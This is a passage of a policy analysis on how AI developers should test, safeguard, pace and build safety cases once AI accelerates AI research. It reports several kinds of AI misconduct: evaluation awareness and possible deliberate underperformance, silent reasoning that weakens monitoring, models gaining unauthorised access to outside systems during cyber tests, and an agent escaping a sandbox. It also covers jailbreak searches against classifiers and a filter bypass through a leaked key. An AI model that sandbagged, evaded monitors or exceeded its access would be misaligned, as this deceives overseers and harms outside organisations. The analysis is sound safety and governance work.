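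Frequent testing also has little value once the tests are saturated, which happens when models score so close to the maximum that further improvement hardly shows. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the June release and could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities without developing more hard tasks. These tasks covered software and research, but Mythos Preview had also reached the ceiling of many of Anthropic's objectively scored tests.

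Studies with human participants leave more room to measure improvement. In the biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, described in the previous section, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so a better model could still show a large improvement. But these studies take a lot of work. The exercise had two scenarios with 16 participants each, and each participant had up to 16 hours, for a total of up to 512 hours before grading. Laboratory studies take even more effort.

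Small studies are also noisy. In the virus protocol trials described earlier, an extra day may have been enough to put the group using Opus 4.5 ahead of the group using its successor. A company that repeated such trials every few weeks, with ten people and slightly different conditions each time, could easily mistake chance for a trend. It would learn more from fewer, larger trials under fixed conditions.

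### Models that recognise tests

Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that in one of the institute's pre-launch tests, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of runs. An alignment evaluation examines how a model chooses to behave, not whether it can plan an experiment or break into a server.

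Anthropic's own figures also come from tests of behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator using tools to read the model's internal states found that awareness of a test shaped a real choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. The post objects that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

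A model that recognises a test of its behaviour can pass by behaving well, but to distort a capability test it would have to deliberately give worse answers than it could. Neither figure shows Mythos 5.2 doing that, so we can't conclude that 96 per cent of biological test results are unreliable. But recognising the test makes such deception possible, and repeating the test does not rule it out.

Staff can look for deliberate underperformance by reading the model's written reasoning, but this check is getting weaker. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, says that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. The more a model can work out silently, the less its written reasoning reveals about whether it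 tried its best.

### When testing itself causes harm

During a cyber test, unlike a biology questionnaire, a model could break into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking evaluations. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

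Anthropic found the first three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed some transcripts, and a fourth case, from January, came to light only in August. Running more cyber tests on more checkpoints would create more opportunities for the same kind of error to cause damage, with more capable models each time. Before testing more often, a developer should have someone check from outside that every test environment is isolated, rather than rely on the evaluation supplier's assurances.

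### Results have to lead to action

A test reduces risk only if a bad result makes the company delay a release, narrow access or strengthen a filter. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so monthly hacking tests could show capability rising without ever requiring anyone to act.

Frequent testing can make a dangerous change easier to miss, because each step looks small when staff compare a model with the one released a few weeks earlier. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in its biological evaluations, and Mowshowitz described the next model's results as "a modest improvement all around". He was not convinced that the method would catch a decisive change in advance.

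The company could keep the test results of the model it was using when it crossed the research automation threshold, and compare every later model with them. It could also state in advance which weaknesses would keep a model below the danger level. Anthropic already seems to have a similar list in mind, because it noted that Opus 5.5 had not overcome several weaknesses it considered "disqualifying" in Mythos 5.1. If it published the list with a test for each weakness, outsiders could see how many remained.

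### Quick tests, with deeper studies to check them

The most practical way to manage the workload is to run two kinds of test on different schedules. OpenAI adopted this approach in April 2025, saying that more frequent releases required evaluations that could keep up.

OpenAI's "Scalable Evaluations" are automated tests used as proxies for a dangerous capability. OpenAI decides beforehand which score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold, and runs the tests on every model covered by its framework before deployment. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, then reviews the results. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "Deep Dive" to check whether OpenAI is interpreting the automated scores correctly. Deep Dives can include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and assessments by outside groups.

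This approach also gives a reason to retest old models. OpenAI treats the abilities found in any single round of testing as a lower bound, because people keep finding better prompts and tools. If AI speeds up that work as well, a model that passed its biology safety tests in the spring might fail them in the autumn, even if its weights haven't changed. Automated tests make it easy to check older models for such changes.

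OpenAI's deeper studies are mostly discretionary. The group may request one, but the framework sets no interval, so OpenAI could rely on automated tests for a year after they stopped tracking the real danger. After crossing the research automation threshold, a company should set a separate trigger for the deeper studies. It could run automated tests on every significant checkpoint and a full human study after each 4-fold gain, or sooner if an automated score jumps or reaches its ceiling.

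At double the baseline pace, a full study would then be due every 3.8 months, which is demanding but feasible if the same team keeps the participants, graders and materials ready. At five times the baseline pace, it would be due every six weeks. If a study took two months to prepare, run and grade, the company would already have surpassed the tested model by the time the results arrived, so it would have to slow down or strengthen its safeguards without waiting for them.

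## Raising safeguards in every domain at once, or halting until they are raised

A developer that can't wait for test results could strengthen its safeguards in every risk domain as soon as it crosses a research automation threshold. Biological filters, cyber filters and protection of the model weights would each move up a level, even if no test had yet shown a model to be more dangerous in biology or hacking. If the developer couldn't strengthen a safeguard in time, it would halt the activity that needed it.

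"Up a level" has a clear meaning only where a framework defines the next level. OpenAI could apply High safeguards to a model that is still below High in biology, but a model already at High would need the Critical standard, which OpenAI hasn't published. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so the company would have to decide what stronger cyber protection means before applying it. A company that wants this option should define the missing levels before it crosses the research threshold, or it will lose the time it meant to save to writing them.

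### Shared safeguards and domain-specific ones

Some safeguards work whatever the danger is. If thieves can't steal a model's weights, they can't use them for biology, hacking or further AI research. However, a misuse classifier, which checks requests and answers and blocks some of them, recognises only the subjects its makers trained it on.

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) package contains both kinds. Anthropic describes more than 100 security controls for the weights, such as requiring two people to approve access and allowing only listed software on staff computers. It also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are large, a low enough limit would give security staff time to notice a theft. At 1 megabyte per second, for example, copying 2 terabytes would take about 23 days.

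The misuse half of the package is deliberately narrow. Its classifiers block extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They aren't designed to stop unrelated misuse, so they wouldn't address a jump in a model's hacking ability. They also aren't designed to stop jailbreaks that unlock only a single answer, or requests for facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

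| Safeguard | What it protects | Main cost of raising it early |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of the weights | Every domain | Slower work for staff |
| Logs and monitoring of internal use | Every domain | Staff time and privacy |
| Automated search for jailbreaks | Any filter that staff test with it | Computing power and repair work |
| Biological and chemical filters | Biology and chemistry | Blocked research |
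| Cyber filters | Hacking | Blocked programming and defensive security work |

When a model crosses a research automation threshold, the company learns that dangerous capabilities may arrive sooner, but not which ones. That is a good reason to strengthen the safeguards shared across domains, which help whichever capabilities arrive. It is a weaker reason to tighten every filter, because some filters would block users' requests to guard against abilities the model doesn't have.

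### The precedent of May 2025

Anthropic has raised safeguards before determining that they were needed. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it concluded in early 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 protections but that later models might, and it began preparing them. In May it launched Claude Opus 4 with the protections on, although it had not yet determined whether the model required them.

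Anthropic wanted to develop, test and refine the protections before it had to depend on them. It could also remove or adjust them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold, so a mistake would have been easy to correct. By February 2026, Anthropic was saying that its most powerful models could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons. The early start therefore gained it nine months at most. If progress had been twice as fast, it would have gained at most four and a half.

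Anthropic activated demanding safeguards because it was unsure about a model's abilities in one domain. This shows that a company can act without waiting for a final test result, but it is a narrower precedent than a cross-domain requirement. Faster AI research played no part in the decision beyond a general worry about "the pace of progress". Half of the safeguards, however, secured the model's weights, which also protected every other domain.

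### An automated red team tested on biological filters

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had tested the automated red-teaming system described earlier on its biological weapons classifiers. The system is part of Anthropic's plan for automated research, and this is the clearest case so far of a measure for research automation helping in another domain.

The system and the bug bounty participants attacked the same three generations of production classifiers using the same eight questions. Anthropic compared the system's result with the best human submission for each of the 24 combinations of question and classifier. The system did better in 23 and equally well in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

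The test was demanding because it compared the system with the best human submission. But the 24 results are not independent, because the same questions recur and a trick that works on one generation of classifier may well work on the next. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself and has not yet published the detailed account it promised, so outsiders can't check how it scored the attacks. Finding a jailbreak also doesn't fix it, so the result is much better evidence of how quickly Anthropic can discover weaknesses than of how few remain.

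The system's speed is its most important feature for other domains. This kind of testing gets faster as AI improves, while biological trials with human participants take about as long however fast AI research moves. If a bounty takes two weeks and the system takes two days, staff can run seven rounds of attack and repair in those two weeks. Anthropic could adapt the system to its cyber filters by writing new questions and a new scoring method, which would be one of the easiest useful steps after crossing the threshold.

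Attackers with a comparable model could automate the search too. They would have to do it through accounts that the developer can watch and ban, so monitoring them becomes more important. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have a system that investigates suspicious patterns across many users with little or no human help. It plans to start with possible cyberattacks on some of its products.

### Blocking legitimate research

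Stronger filters interfere with useful work most in biology, where it can look identical to dangerous work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked several attempts to use its models for research that could have aided biological weapons development. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reported that the company banned the accounts but did not allege that the researchers meant harm. The same kind of research can lead to vaccines and treatments.

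In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), one expert warned that the biological abilities of AI tools could let attackers "hide in plain sight" behind research that seemed legitimate. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, wanted only trusted researchers to have access to tools with this level of ability.

Vetting researchers makes more sense than tightening a filter for everyone, because the content of a request often can't reveal its purpose. But checking thousands of laboratories takes time, so a company that has crossed the research threshold should build the vetting programme before it needs to tighten the filter. If it tightens the filter first, biologists lose access until the company approves them.

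### Eleven months with the filters off

The contractor gap described earlier began in the month Anthropic activated ASL-3. It affected the platforms where contractors chat with models to give training feedback. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors were responsible for vetting them. Anthropic judged that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job at one of those vendors.

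The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It switched off the blocking and the logging, so nobody reviewing the logs could have noticed that anything was missing. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan everything the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

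That is reassuring, but it depends heavily on Sonnet 5's judgment, because staff read only 92 transcripts out of 133 million exchanges. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but it corrected its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", which the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* calls a "quiet retroactive downgrade". Anthropic also concluded that other unknown gaps were now more likely.

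Another failure on the same platforms had already come to light. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, and for about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it found out only through an outside tip.

A company that raises every safeguard at once will add new filters, exemptions and access routes while its staff are busiest, which is when mistakes like the contractor gap are easiest to make. It could test every route daily with harmless requests that the filters should block, and alert staff when one gets through. This could have exposed that gap within a day. Such testing would cost far less than a new generation of filters, and might add more protection.

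### Security against states is not ready

A company can tighten a filter in days, but making its model weights more secure takes much longer. The ASL-3 controls mainly target sophisticated attackers who don't work for states. Anthropic expects that defending against state-backed thieves would require roughly RAND level 4, which it has not announced reaching.

Anthropic's roadmap suggests that it hasn't finished raising its security safeguards. It aims to achieve "a strong majority" of its listed key security improvements by 1 July 2027. It has built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security, but it focused on how much the restrictions would slow staff down and left matching physical protection for later. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, it was more optimistic and planned to run models in isolated environments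 in the near future.

In the roadmap, Anthropic thought its systems might automate or dramatically accelerate research as soon as early 2027, and expected to have met most of its goals by then. But it declared the threshold met in November 2026, almost eight months before the security deadline. At double the old pace, AI would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in about fifteen months. This is the strongest argument for starting on shared safeguards well before the threshold, because a company that waits until it crosses the threshold can't have them ready when it needs them.

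### Attackers who use other models

Raising one company's safeguards doesn't stop people from using another model. An attacker could use an open model, which anyone can download and run, or buy access to a closed model from someone who resells it illicitly.

A developer can limit resold access by checking who its customers are and investigating odd patterns of use, but it has no control over an open model running on an attacker's own computer. The developer's filters are therefore most valuable while its model can do something dangerous that no open model can, and they lose value as open models catch up.

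This limits what cyber filters can achieve, but if they keep a new hacking ability out of general use for several months, defenders can use the time to fix their systems. Protecting the weights is more directly relevant to this problem, because a stolen model could become another one that anyone can download.

### When and what to halt

A developer needs to halt when a model will reach the danger level before its safeguards are ready. At the baseline pace, the earlier worst case for testing gives 2.2 months of warning before the danger level. Anthropic took nine weeks, or about 2.1 months, to go from announcing Mythos Preview to releasing a version with filters, so safeguards that took as long would be ready just in time. At double the pace, there would be only 1.1 months of warning, and the developer would have to hold the model back for about a month.

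Waiting for security against states would take far longer. A company that stopped until it had finished a programme like Anthropic's would stop for most of a year, perhaps longer if isolated networks proved difficult. Halting until the safeguards are ready could therefore mean a delay that few customers would notice or one that makes a company lose its place among the leaders.

The right activity to halt also depends on which safeguard is missing:

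- If a misuse filter isn't ready, the company can delay the public release and keep working on it.
- If it can't control insiders, it has to restrict the model's use inside the company too.
- If it can't protect the weights, it should avoid training a more dangerous model, since delaying the release does little to stop a thief.

Stopping all training would cover every domain at once, but thieves could still steal the models that already exist.

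### Should one company halt alone?

The best argument for a company to halt on its own is that misaligned models and malicious insiders are no less dangerous to it when its competitors carry on. The company also doesn't have to know whether biology or hacking will become dangerous next, because stopping the research delays both.

Some employees have reached a similar conclusion. Michael Parekh, a technology writer, relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their most capable internal models can be released safely. People at both companies are now also debating whether to train new ones.

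Short halts are also possible. In September, after one of its agents broke out of a sandbox, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, writes that this came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI has not put a figure on that cost, but two months later it was still releasing leading models.

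Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed companies could do so safely.

The point about authoritarian states is a serious objection to a long halt but a weak one to a pause of a few weeks, unless a rival state is only weeks behind. Lost benefits count against a pause of any length, although delaying a new model by a month rarely delays a new medicine by a month. The case against a halt depends mostly on the claim that companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this claim without really arguing for it.

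Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, takes almost the opposite position for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, the group thinks development should resume as slowly as possible without losing.

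The two sides disagree mainly about how long safety will take. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will require many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and that only an international agreement can provide enough time. Amodei writes as though careful work by companies and democratic governments could achieve much of this reduction in risk. Amodei's view is reasonable for biological filters, which take months, but much less well supported for aligning systems that do most of their own research, since nobody has shown how long that will take.

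### Amodei's case for slowing down

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a middle course between halting and racing. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. He had become convinced of this over the preceding few months, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. He expected progress to seem fast even with the slowdown.

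For biology and hacking, a slower pace works like a larger safety buffer. A company that slowed from double the baseline pace to the baseline would regain its 2.2 months of warning without improving any tests. It would regain this warning in every domain at once, including any that its framework doesn't cover.

Critics question the motive behind the plan. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that the calls for pacing may be sincere but thinks extra time would also help the leading companies strategically. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on ever larger models may not be the best sales pitch. A commercial motive wouldn't make a slowdown less useful, but it is a good reason to have outsiders check that the slowdown is happening.

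Mowshowitz makes a more fundamental objection, to Anthropic's case for staying in front. Anthropic argues partly that a leading company can pull the others towards better safety practices. But staying in front also encourages the others to race, and Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without leading, though less powerfully. Anthropic could therefore slow down and keep much of the influence it values.

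### What a 14-day wait would achieve

On 30 November, Amodei announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that improves the capabilities of future models. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Parekh adds that Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for a future law, and that Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

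The mathematician Häggström (2026) was scathing about the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour doesn't help and the driver needs to stop. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from dangerously capable AI, and even then the waits would add only 84 days in total.

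A simple calculation supports much of his criticism. Anthropic released its last two Mythos models ten weeks apart. The table shows how waiting would affect a company moving at twice its old pace, assuming every generation takes ten weeks and all capability research stops during the wait.

| Wait after each model | Time per generation | Pace relative to the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 days | 2.0 |
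| 14 days | 84 days | 1.7 |
| 60 days | 130 days | 1.1 |
| 90 days | 160 days | 0.9 |

On these assumptions, 14 days would remove about a third of the acceleration, while 60 to 90 days would roughly cancel it. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could continue research with the previous model and prepare experiments for the new one. Delaying pretraining by six weeks probably slows Anthropic more in the short run, although that delay happens only once.

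The wait could still be useful for other risks if Anthropic used it for testing. Two weeks is enough for automated biological and cyber tests and automated jailbreak searches, but usually too short to organise and grade a trial with human participants. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow for both. But the rule as announced restricts only capability research. It doesn't require any tests in those two weeks or prevent staff from using the model for other work.

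Anthropic has also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI progress by 15 January 2027. It says in its roadmap that its existing proposals focus on stopping the deployment of dangerous systems, but that automated research "could accelerate progress faster than governance or safety measures can keep up". The framework will offer options to policymakers, so it won't necessarily bind Anthropic. Anthropic may also choose not to publish it, as long as it explains why.

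### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that OpenAI had been calling for a slower race since at least September. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the company might slow down and seek coordination with other developers, although an industry-wide agreement could face antitrust challenges, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* (2026). Siegler (2026) notes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body to test frontier models across the industry, and that other AI leaders have endorsed the idea.

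In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI calls for "evolving limits" on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and says that passing each threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. OpenAI says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

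This proposal resembles raising safeguards in every domain before going further, except that the trigger is general capability rather than a test in each domain. But it doesn't specify where the first limit lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, thought it amounted to no limits at all. That is too harsh for a first proposal, though it would be fair if the companies still hadn't agreed on a number after several more model generations.

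OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If a model gives the correct next word or word fragment a typical probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and a better model scores lower. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called pretraining loss. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures even though they help competitors see where it stands, because he considered shared safety measures more urgent.

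A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on computing power. Better algorithms can make a model more capable without more computing power, but its perplexity will usually show the improvement. This matters after AI has begun to speed up research, because it helps produce better algorithms.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal and published the company's own loss curve. But he identified three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

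Most importantly, loss does not measure anything a model learns during reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) give the figures for four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's internal score for overall capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
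| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. The problem is especially serious for biology and hacking, because models learn to solve science problems and write code during reinforcement learning. A company could stay within the limit while its models became much better at finding software flaws.

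Kaplan also thinks companies could evade the limit with almost no downside by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss but not the model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared, so its perplexity would make it look less capable than it was.

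He also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore reduce the danger from pretraining while increasing the danger from reinforcement learning.

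Pachocki had anticipated part of this. He listed advances outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies among the weaknesses of his idea, and he wanted limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity limit would be good but weaker than other ways of pacing, and could form one part of a better system. That seems right, since Kaplan's examples are a strong case against relying on loss alone but not against using it at all.

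Kaplan would track three more things: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first would have covered o3, and the last would make research automation itself part of the limit. None measures biology or hacking abilities separately. A company that stayed within such limits would have more time to prepare for both, but would still need tests in each domain to decide which filters its next model required.

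## Requiring an affirmative safety case

A developer can know what its model is able to do, and filter some of its answers, without knowing whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. An affirmative safety case is the developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A developer that can't make this argument has to wait, even if nobody has shown that the system is dangerous.

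### Where safety cases come from

Britain developed much of the practice after industrial disasters. Two years after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, Parliament introduced a licensing system that required nuclear site operators to justify the safety of their sites to inspectors. In 1988, an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case, and since the regulations of 1992, the regulator has had to accept an operator's case before the operator can run a platform. Railways, air traffic control and military aviation adopted similar systems.

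A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. Suppose an operator claims that its crew would survive a fire. Its evidence is a test in which the walls of the refuge kept out smoke for an hour. Its argument is that lifeboats and helicopters can evacuate everyone in less than an hour. If evacuation takes two hours, the wall test is still accurate but the claim is false. Many safety cases fail this way, because the argument connecting good evidence to the claim is wrong.

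Researchers began adapting the method to advanced AI in 2024. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, stress that a case also needs a scope: which system, used by whom, and under what conditions. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument a developer could make:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Controls such as monitoring and restricted access would prevent one.
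- The model is trustworthy, even though it could cause one.
- AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the model to be safe.

The inability argument is the easiest to support with tests. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a version for hacking. The developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker, chooses test tasks that stand in for the difficult steps, and gives the model good tools and instructions. If the model still fails, the developer argues that it couldn't manage a real attack either. Developers can no longer make this argument for the strongest models, since Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems. They have to argue instead that their controls are adequate, which is harder because attackers keep adapting to them.

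### Test results, Risk Reports and safety cases

In the biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but that result alone isn't enough to decide whether to release the model.

A Risk Report estimates the danger but doesn't have to conclude that it is acceptable. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic could have written "high" and still met its duty to publish, whereas a safety case that reached that conclusion would have failed.

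The misalignment section of the August report is nevertheless built much like a safety case, with numbered claims that Mowshowitz goes through. Claim 1 is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning they couldn't plan or carry out much without leaving traces. Claim 3 is that severe misalignment that shows up across many situations is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic acknowledges that if Claim 1 is false, many of the other claims fail too. This format is useful because critics know which claim to challenge first. The report's treatment of weapons and automated research is less formal.

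### Anthropic's requirement, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic first linked the idea to automated research in October 2024. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* described its new assessments as "inspired by safety case methodologies". For models that could automate entry-level research or dramatically speed up progress, Anthropic expected to require "a strong affirmative case" about models pursuing misaligned goals.

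When Anthropic split that threshold in two in March 2025, the expectation became a firm requirement at the lower level. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model reached that level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would then have to identify the most immediate risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. It would describe the models' capabilities, the evidence about their alignment, its safeguards and its overall reasoning. Anthropic expected to require a similar case at the higher level, dramatic acceleration.

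The requirement never applied to any model. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but said that ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on such assessments, Anthropic had already promised a misalignment report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 the same day. METR (2026) reviewed that report in two successive versions.

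Anthropic had also practiced for future obligations under the policy. That was the explicit purpose of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered the models it had deployed by the summer of 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) followed in October. By early 2026, Anthropic was doing much of the work that an affirmative case requires, although it was not obliged to.

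Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the obligation with regular Risk Reports and a recommended "strong argument".

| | Affirmative case (2025) | Risk Report (since 2026) | "Strong argument" (since 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When due | When a model can automate entry-level research | Every three to six months | At the current research automation threshold |
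| Subject | Misaligned models | Misaligned models, automated research, biological and chemical weapons | Misuse, theft, insiders and misaligned models |
| Must show that risk is acceptable | Yes | No | Yes |
| Binding on Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Only in certain competitive conditions |

### What Anthropic gained and lost

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgment. If staff had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down on its own, perhaps for years. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. A Risk Report relieves this pressure because staff can report whatever level of risk they find.

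He also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can neither show that risk is low nor convince anyone that it is high. Anthropic was still in this zone more than nine months after it turned on its ASL-3 protections, because even a well-resourced randomised trial had not given it compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. A company that had to stop whenever it entered this zone might stop for a long time without persuading its competitors to stop too.

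The reports have partly proved him right. In an August report, Anthropic disclosed the gap in its contractor filters, an unreleased model, and several training mistakes. Mowshowitz had doubted that such reports would be useful, but after reading this one he wrote that he had been wrong.

Anthropic no longer bears the burden of proof it accepted in its 2025 policy, which required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show the model was safely below it. The current research automation threshold is also much harder to reach, so it no longer serves as an early trigger. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers the lack of any gate before deployment the most important omission. A commenter replying to Karnofsky's post calls the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise", because Anthropic employees had told the commenter more than a dozen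 times that the policy bound the company.

Karnofsky's argument is stronger against the old security requirement than against the affirmative case. The pressure he describes came mostly from the higher thresholds, where Anthropic expected to need security against state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to achieve that within two years without pausing or nearly pausing. The affirmative case at the lower threshold was much more achievable, and Anthropic was already writing similar reports, so it could have kept that requirement and dropped the security commitment.

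### A case about misalignment leaves out misuse

Anthropic's 2025 requirement would not have covered biology or hacking even if the company had kept it, because the safety case only had to address models pursuing misaligned goals. Even if Anthropic proved that its model had no such goals, a biologist could still get help with a weapon by lying about the purpose of an experiment. A model that helps because it lacks information is not misaligned under the definition in Anthropic's August report. A thief could also retrain a stolen copy, whatever the original model's goals.

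Anthropic's February 2026 report illustrates this boundary. While checking for misalignment, Anthropic tested Claude Gov, a version of Sonnet 4.5 adjusted to refuse less often in classified government work. The model cooperated much more often with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse, in some cases beyond what Anthropic had intended. Anthropic noted that this might matter for misuse, but did not consider it "highly relevant to the threat model discussed here". That was correct for a section on misalignment, but the example shows that a finding that matters for biology or hacking can appear in a misalignment case without affecting its conclusion.

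The 2025 policy had separate biological thresholds. For cyber misuse it included only a commitment to continuing assessment, so no part of it would have required a safety case about that risk.

### A case that covers every domain

A cross-domain case would start from a single top claim, for example that until the case expires, the company's development and use of its models, internally and externally, will not significantly raise the chance of a catastrophe. Each risk domain would then need its own sub-claim.

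| Domain | Sub-claim | Main evidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Neither novices nor expert teams can get significant help with a weapon | Trials with human participants, jailbreak searches, daily checks that filters are on | A trial score above a limit set in advance, or a universal jailbreak that staff can't fix |
| Cyberattack | Attackers can't get help with a catastrophic attack before defenders fix the flaws it needs | Attack exercises on isolated networks, records of unfiltered access, repair times | A model completes a kind of attack that earlier models couldn't |
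| Misaligned AI | No model can carry out serious sabotage without someone noticing in time | Audits of behaviour, limits on access, tests of whether monitors catch planted sabotage | Monitors miss planted sabotage |
| Automated AI research | Capabilities won't grow faster than the case assumes | Benchmark trends, computing power, estimates of algorithmic progress | The measured pace exceeds the assumed pace |

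The automated research sub-claim supports the other three, because it determines how long their evidence stays valid. All four also depend on nobody being able to steal the weights, since a thief can remove the filters, and on the evidence being genuine. A developer would have to argue for both of these claims separately, because a failure in either would undermine the safety case in several domains at once.

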